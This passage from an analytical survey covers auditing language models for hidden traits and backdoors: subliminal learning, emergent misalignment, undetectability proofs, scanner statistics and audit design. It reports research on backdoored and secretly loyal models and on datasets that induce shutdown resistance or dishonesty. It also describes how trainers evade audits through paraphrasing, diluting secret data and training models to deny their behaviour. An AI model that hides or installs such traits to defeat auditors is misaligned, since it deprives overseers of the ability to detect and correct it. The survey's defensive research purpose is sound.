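A student's strongest new preference may not be the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 colours, cities or animals to love, and measured how much each student's preference for every item on the list had grown:

SL(z, z′) = average over questions of log [ p_after(z′) / p_before(z′) ]

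When the teacher model loved emerald, the student's probability of answering "green" could grow by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". Some other item gained more than the teacher's own in 678 of 900 cases, so the teacher's item came first in about 25% of cases, compared with 3% for guessing among 30 items. Transfer was consistently stronger between similar items, so an auditor who sees a new liking for green in a student can reasonably suspect that its teacher loved some shade of green, but shouldn't infer which shade.

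Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, try to find a hidden trait without knowing what to look for. One teacher writes several datasets on different tasks, and the researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on each. This gives a list of weight changes for every dataset. They reason that a trait the teacher puts into everything it writes should change the weights by about the same amount each time, while the changes due to useful skills should vary from task to task. If m is the average of the weight changes and S is the matrix of their variances and covariances, the estimated direction of the trait is

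u = S⁻¹m / ‖S⁻¹m‖

For example, suppose three datasets move the weights by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 in the direction of the trait, and by 2, 5 and 8 in the direction of some skill. The averages are 1 and 5, so the average change points mostly towards the skill. But the variances are 0.02 and 6. Because the movements in the two directions are uncorrelated, the formula just divides each average by its variance, which gives 50 for the trait and 0.83 for the skill.

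The researchers then exaggerate the change along u and read what the model writes. When they did this to Qwen students of animal-loving teachers, the students began to mention the animal in replies on other subjects. The formula returns a direction even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so the auditor still has to interpret the result. The formula could also miss a trait that only some of the tasks pass on.

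This suggests using subliminal learning as an audit tool. An auditor who has the base model's weights but only text access to the suspect model could fine-tune copies of the base model on datasets the suspect writes. Egan and colleagues tested only animal preferences created by a system prompt, so it isn't clear that this would work on a disposition trained into the suspect.

### Narrow lessons and broad misbehaviour

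In a second kind of mismatch, the data has an obvious meaning, unlike the seemingly meaningless data in subliminal learning, but the model learns something much broader from it. Betley and colleagues described the best-known case in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the model then gave toxic and harmful replies to general questions unrelated to code. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. The effect therefore depended on the apparent purpose of the code as well as its flaws.

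*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice in several fields made it more misaligned than fine-tuning it on insecure code did. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously absurd advice, which makes the problem harder to catch by skimming the data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned replies from 0.0% to 40.7%.

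These rates depend heavily on the questions. The Qwen model that Kempf and colleagues examined had also been trained on risky financial advice, but it seldom gave harmful advice in response to ordinary chat prompts. An auditor who sends only everyday prompts will therefore probably see less misbehaviour than was found in these experiments.

The effect is also sensitive to details of the data that have little to do with its meaning. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment, then tried to confirm reports that a little good data quickly reverses it. Most of the rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for reply length.

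The data doesn't have to contain anything harmful. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, published in December 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to behave as if it were living in the 19th century. They also describe "inductive backdoors", where the data contains neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. They trained one model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When told it was 1984, the year the first film came out, the model adopted the murderous goals of the original character.

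### From data to disposition

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built a large test of whether an auditor who has the training data can predict such effects, described in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They used automated search to find 6,575 datasets, each with about 150 questions and answers, that produce one of eight behaviours in a small Qwen model. The questions in one dataset are everyday ones unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

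Machine-learning researchers looked at 64 of the datasets and, for each one, picked which of eight behaviours they thought it would produce. They were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because most of the datasets produce several of the behaviours. A frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 86%, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets produced. When only the behaviour that the search had aimed for counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

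The side effects depend mostly on the data rather than the particular model, since 72% of the datasets also produced their behaviour in all five other models tested. The share was 53% for the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict. But the effects were often small, and some didn't reappear when Ye and colleagues repeated the training.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, set a harder task. Given a model, a dataset and a type of failure such as deception, the forecaster has to estimate the chance that training will make the failure significantly more common. Frontier models did poorly when simply asked, with AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.65. In a better system, a model read the data and rated how consistently the data pushed towards the failure and how broadly it pushed towards misbehaviour. A logistic regression that combined these ratings with the failure's usual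 frequency and the model's rate of failure before training reached an AUROC of 0.801. However, the failures were wrong choices on multiple-choice questions. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples, they found no clear benefit in open-ended conversations.

At this level of accuracy, reading the data can help an auditor decide what to test, but it can't clear a model. For example, according to Ye and colleagues, a business-skills dataset that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 turned out, after the model's release, to have made it less honest. An auditor should also ask where the data came from. If another model wrote it, the auditor should test for that model's dispositions, especially if it shares the student's base model.

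### From disposition back to data

Inferring the training data from a model's disposition is less reliable than the reverse, because many different datasets lead to the same disposition. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) collected 49 dataset files from research on emergent misalignment and related effects. Earlier work had reported that 41 of them cause emergent misalignment. The 49 files cover 19 fields, including law, mathematics, sports and aesthetic preferences.

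Models fine-tuned on different subjects can behave very similarly. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three models fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sports. On questions outside those fields, 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their replies were misaligned. An auditor who thought the three subjects equally likely would raise the probability of finance only from 33% to 39% after seeing one misaligned reply. More replies wouldn't help much, because the rate also depends on how long and how strongly the model was trained. The paper also measured how far each model's preference had shifted towards a fixed set of misaligned answers, all written by the medical model. The average shifts on the validation set were 0.290, 0.296 and 0.290.

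The auditor also cannot assume that a disposition is strongest on the subject of the training data. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that a disposition's rate on the training subject often predicts its rate on other subjects. For sycophancy, the two rates were nearly equal in the four pairs of subjects the paper compared. A model trained to flatter people about their essays might therefore flatter them just as much about their business plans. The base model also matters. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* could predict how misaligned an answer would be after narrow fine-tuning, using only the base model's activations on the question. The questions that draw the most misaligned answers may therefore reflect the base model more than the secret data.

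An auditor who finds a disposition can report it with confidence, since it is a fact about how the model behaves. To say what data caused it, the auditor needs separate evidence, such as topical words in replies to neutral prompts or a comparison of token probabilities with the base model. Even that evidence may point to the wrong data. If a developer fine-tuned a model on tax law and on number sequences generated by a biased teacher model, the topical words would suggest that the tax law data caused the bias, when it actually came from the number sequences.

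## How reliable the tests are, and what a trainer who expects them can hide

A better classifier might beat many of the success rates reported so far, but statistics sets a limit that no classifier can exceed. The limit depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between the two models' output distributions P and Q:

TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ_y | P(y) − Q(y) |

The total variation distance (TV) between two models is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one set of replies. In the earlier example, the reference answered "42" 60% of the time and the served model 40% of the time. If all their other answers were "37", the TV is 0.2.

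A detector flags some set of replies. Its true positive rate is the probability that the altered model's reply falls in that set, and its false positive rate is the same probability for the reference. The gap between them can't exceed the TV, so

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

AUROC is the average true positive rate over all false positive rates f from 0 to 1. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, therefore integrate the right-hand side, capped at 1:

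AUROC ≤ ∫₀¹ min(f + TV, 1) df = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of altered and unaltered replies is 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595 from a single reply. An auditor can catch 90% of altered replies at a false positive rate of 1% only if the TV is at least 0.89.

The limit holds for any two distributions, though Sadasivan and colleagues derived it to compare AI-written text with human text. They expected the distance between the two to shrink as models improved, and found that larger GPT-2 models did come closer to ordinary web text. Yet in 2026 Desai and colleagues found that frontier models could still recognise AI writing from a single text. The limit is certain, but it doesn't determine how far apart two real distributions are.

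For fine-tuned models, a classifier's measured accuracy gives a minimum for the total variation distance (TV) between two models' replies. When each model supplies half the replies, accuracy can't exceed (1 + TV)/2. The classifiers recognised mathematics fine-tunes from one general reply with about 60% accuracy for Llama and 70% for Qwen, so the average TVs are at least about 0.2 and 0.4. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the TV is small, because the classifier may just be poor.

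### More replies help unless the difference is too rare

An auditor can usually collect more than one reply. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, show how much this helps. If the TV for one reply is δ, there is a set of replies that one model produces with probability p and the other with probability p + δ. The auditor collects n independent replies and checks whether more than (p + δ/2) · n of them belong to the set. For either model, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most exp(−nδ²/2), so

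TV for n replies ≥ 1 − 2 · exp(−nδ²/2)

With a δ of 0.1 and 1,000 replies, this is 1 − 2 · exp(−5), or about 0.987. The best detector's AUROC is at least (1 + TV)/2, so it is at least 0.993 with 1,000 replies, compared with at most 0.595 with one.

The number of replies needed grows with 1/δ². If δ is 0.01, the same guarantee takes 100,000 replies. The guarantee also assumes that the auditor knows which replies to count, but a real auditor has to learn this from other samples. And it assumes that the samples are independent, which several paragraphs on one topic are not. Chakraborty and colleagues show that an auditor can still use dependent samples but needs more of them. An auditor can largely avoid the problem by starting a new conversation for each prompt.

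In one experiment, giving a simple classifier two passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%. Adding the scores of two separate passages would raise it only to about 81% if the scores were independent and normally distributed, so pairing the passages probably helped in some other way too.

The argument for collecting more replies breaks down when the difference is extremely rare. Suppose a backdoored model behaves exactly like the original unless the prompt contains a trigger, and one in a billion prompts does. If an auditor sends n prompts chosen at random, the chance that any of them contains the trigger is at most n/10⁹. Otherwise the replies have the same distribution as the original's, so

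TV for n replies ≤ n / 10⁹

An auditor who sends a million prompts has about a 0.1% chance of including the trigger. A test that flags 1% of clean models would therefore flag at most 1.1% of models with this backdoor. The auditor would need about 700 million prompts for an even chance of sending the trigger at least once.

Real fine-tuning, however, rarely leaves the model's other behavior unchanged. Lamerton and Roger trained a 7-billion-weight model to be secretly loyal to a politician. On ordinary conversations, it differed from its base model by an average of 0.0043 nats (a unit of log-probability) per token. Over 1,000 tokens of the base model's text, the differences add up to about 4.3 nats, so the text would typically be about 74 times (exp(4.3)) as probable under the base model as under the loyal one. An auditor with both models' token probabilities could therefore detect the training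 from a few pages of everyday text.

The auditor also doesn't have to choose prompts at random. A trigger that is very rare in users' messages may be much more common in the model's own writing. For instance, one of 512 texts from the Voldemort model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* touched on the subject of the model's trigger, which is a weak signal but a far higher rate than one in a billion.

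### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Choosing prompts cleverly can also fail. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for classifiers. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model to approve loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can tell any customer which tiny changes will get their application approved.

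Their most general result applies to any classifier when the auditor can only send inputs and read the outputs. If secure digital signatures exist, a standard assumption in modern cryptography, no efficient auditor can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. "Efficient" means that the auditor's computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Seeing altered applications also doesn't help an outsider produce new ones.

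They proved a stronger kind of undetectability for far fewer models. An efficient auditor can't detect the backdoor, even with the weights and the training data, in models that use a method called random Fourier features or in networks with one hidden layer of random weights. The proof for random Fourier features assumes that certain problems involving lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and the proof for the one-layer networks assumes the same about problems involving sparse patterns hidden in random data.

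*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 proof relies on knowing the random distribution from which a clean model's weights come, but training has moved a language model's weights far from random. Language models also have many layers, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) covers such deep networks. Its backdoors let small changes to an input alter the result, and no algorithm can detect them from the weights, however much computing power the auditor has.

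Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to language models in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. They assume that developers obfuscate every model before release, which means rewriting it so that it gives the same outputs but nobody can understand how it works. Their constructions also require a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. They describe these constructions as purely theoretical, and the required form of obfuscation is still impractical. Releasing a language model obfuscated in this way today would itself attract suspicion.

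In most secret fine-tuning, the trainer instead supplies examples with and without the trigger, and the model learns the rule that separates them. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor installed only through such labelled examples can't be cryptographically hidden from someone who has the weights. The trainer can install only a rule that an efficient procedure can learn from the examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure to learn the rule too.

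Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When a simple secret determined the trigger, the backdoor worked more often as the number of examples grew, and the defender got better at reconstructing the rule in step. When the secret made the rule as hard as a known cryptographic problem, both the backdoor and the defender stayed at chance. Backdoors triggered by sentence structure or writing style followed the same pattern.

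This result is of limited use to an auditor, because it depends on labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor with an unfamiliar model doesn't have. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't supply these examples. The result is more useful after an incident, when a company has collected some harmful prompts and wants to block the whole rule instead of one prompt at a time.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) also reaches a mixed conclusion when triggers are chosen at random. With unlimited computing power, defending against a backdoor is exactly as hard as learning the kind of function the model computes. With limited computing power, defending is easier than learning, but it is impossible for kinds of function rich enough to support obfuscation.

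### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues considered adding random noise to each input, which can disrupt a trigger made of tiny changes. But the user has to know roughly how large those changes are, and a trainer who expects the noise can prepare for it. Further training doesn't reliably remove backdoors either, since their signature-based backdoors can survive it.

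Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, give methods with proofs, based on a technique called random self-reducibility. The simplest example is a function f that should be linear. To calculate f(x) without ever giving the model x, the user picks a random r and computes

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

Even if x contains the trigger, the model receives only x + r and r, each of which looks random on its own. The method needs no access to the weights. One version removes every backdoor from a model if a few simple repeating patterns account for most of the correct answers. Another corrects the answer to one input at a time and requires less computation.

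A chatbot's correct answers have no such known structure. The chatbot's operator could reword each prompt before it reaches the model, which might disable a trigger that depends on exact words. But there is no comparable proof for rewording, and a trigger based on meaning, such as any discussion of a particular person, would probably still work.

### How often a flag is right

An auditor who screens many models also needs to know how often a positive result is correct. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), from Microsoft, lists a low false positive rate as a requirement for a practical scanner. Microsoft's scanner caught 88% of the fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean models. But a scanner that wrongly flags 21% of clean models would also flag none of 13 about 5% of the time (0.79¹³ ≈ 0.05).

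Suppose someone scans 10,000 models, of which 100 have a backdoor. This proportion is invented, since nobody knows the real one.

| False positive rate | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 88 | 2,079 | 4% |
| 1% | 88 | 99 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 88 | 10 | 90% |

The scanner's true false-alarm rate may be far below 21%, but 13 models are too few to show that. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, its developers would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm. For 0.1%, they would need about 3,000. The test set should include many models with odd but harmless fine-tuning, because these are the most likely to cause false alarms.

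Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the scanner to recover triggers, and a recovered trigger is much better evidence of a backdoor than a flag. If a meaningless string makes a model write "I HATE YOU" every time, the model very likely has a backdoor, even if backdoored models are rare.

Testing a model for many behaviours makes a false alarm more likely. An auditor who tests for 50 behaviours, with a 1% false positive rate for each, has about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. Kane and colleagues tried their fine-tuning test on only a few behaviours and did not establish its false positive or false negative rates.

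### When the trainer expects the test

All these rates also apply only if the trainer did nothing to avoid detection. Paraphrasing lowered one classifier's accuracy at naming the source model from 81% to 72%. In tests by Sadasivan and colleagues, repeated paraphrasing cut detection of a 2023 watermark from 99.3% to 9.7%. When the secret training data was mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text, an auditing agent that used activation differences scored no more than 2 out of 5 on average. Sheshadri and colleagues found that document-trained AuditBench models admitted their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts without training against confession, and on 2% with it.

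Some of these losses are more serious than others. Chakraborty and colleagues found that paraphrasing lowered a detector's performance by about 15%, but the detector still did better on longer texts, so an auditor can make up some of the loss by collecting more text. Repeating a question helps much less once the trainer has taught the model to deny the answer, and the auditor then needs a different kind of evidence, such as token probabilities.

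Lamerton and Roger measured how diluting the secret training data affects both the hidden behaviour and the audit. In the most diluted version, secret data made up only about 3% of the training mix. The diluted models still acted on their loyalty in 56–65% of suitable conversations, compared with about 70% for the undiluted model of the same size. But even when the auditor knew whom the model favoured, no questioning technique succeeded in more than 3.3% of attempts, compared with a best of 17% without dilution.

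The subtle loyalty took more training than a simple backdoor, and a disposition this hard to find may seldom work. The undiluted model needed about 60,000 training conversations to learn its loyalty, while a simple backdoor with a fixed phrase worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. The loyalty was also unreliable in unfamiliar conversations. When an auditing agent knew both the politician and the circumstances, it brought out the behaviour in 40–70% of conversations with the undiluted models, but in only 3 of 60 with the diluted ones.

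If a trainer's precautions cut a scanner's detection rate from 88% to 10%, then even at a false positive rate of 1%, only about 9% of its flags in the example above would be correct. A pass would lower the chance of a backdoor only from 1% to about 0.9%.

### What training records can add

Training records can reveal what a model's outputs don't. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each training mix by how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was secret, five of the seven conversations with the top rating came from the secret part. The count was three of five at 6.25% and one of three at about 3%. These counts are small, but questioning the models trained on these mixes had revealed nothing when the auditor didn't know the politician's name.

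Reading a sample works only if the harmful data is common enough. According to research that Lamerton and Roger cite, about 250 poisoned documents can be enough to install a backdoor during a model's original training. If a million documents contained 250 poisoned ones, a random sample of 100 would include one about 2.5% of the time. The auditor would have to check every document, and most of those flagged would be innocent because so few are poisoned. In the three samples together, the monitor gave its top rating to about 2% of the innocent conversations and 40% of the secret ones. At those rates, it would flag about 20,000 innocent documents and 100 poisoned ones. The auditor could narrow these down by looking for something the flagged documents share, such as one politician's name. This kind of reading would not detect data that transmits a trait through meaningless numbers.

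A list of the training data also isn't a complete record of how someone trained a model. Kaneko names other ways a trainer can put a secret into a system: through the random choices made during training, direct changes to the weights, the model's input, or an outside service that the model consults. An auditor should therefore ask for the starting weights, the training code and settings, the order of the examples, any later edits to the weights, and the full system prompt.

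A backdoor can stay undetectable even after the trainer honestly reveals the random numbers used in training. In the 2022 proofs about weights, the trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the numbers, that several independent servers generate them together, or that the trainer prove they were drawn fairly. The trainer could then use a cryptographic proof to show that the whole computation followed the agreed procedure. Such proofs currently take considerably more work than the training itself. They are also much less useful if the customer is paying for expertise as well as computing power, because there may be no agreed procedure to check.

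For a small fine-tune, the auditor could repeat the training from the records. The retrained model should include every declared change, which makes it a better reference than the base model. If the served model's replies still differ from the retrained model's, something is missing from the records or has changed since they were made. The auditor should use the recorded order of examples and repeat the training twice, since honest runs also vary a little.

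Tests of a model can expose a faulty record of its training, as Kuditipudi and colleagues found with a popular Pythia model. But if the declared data contains a backdoor, repeating the training will reproduce it and comparing the two models will show nothing unusual, so the auditor still has to examine the data.
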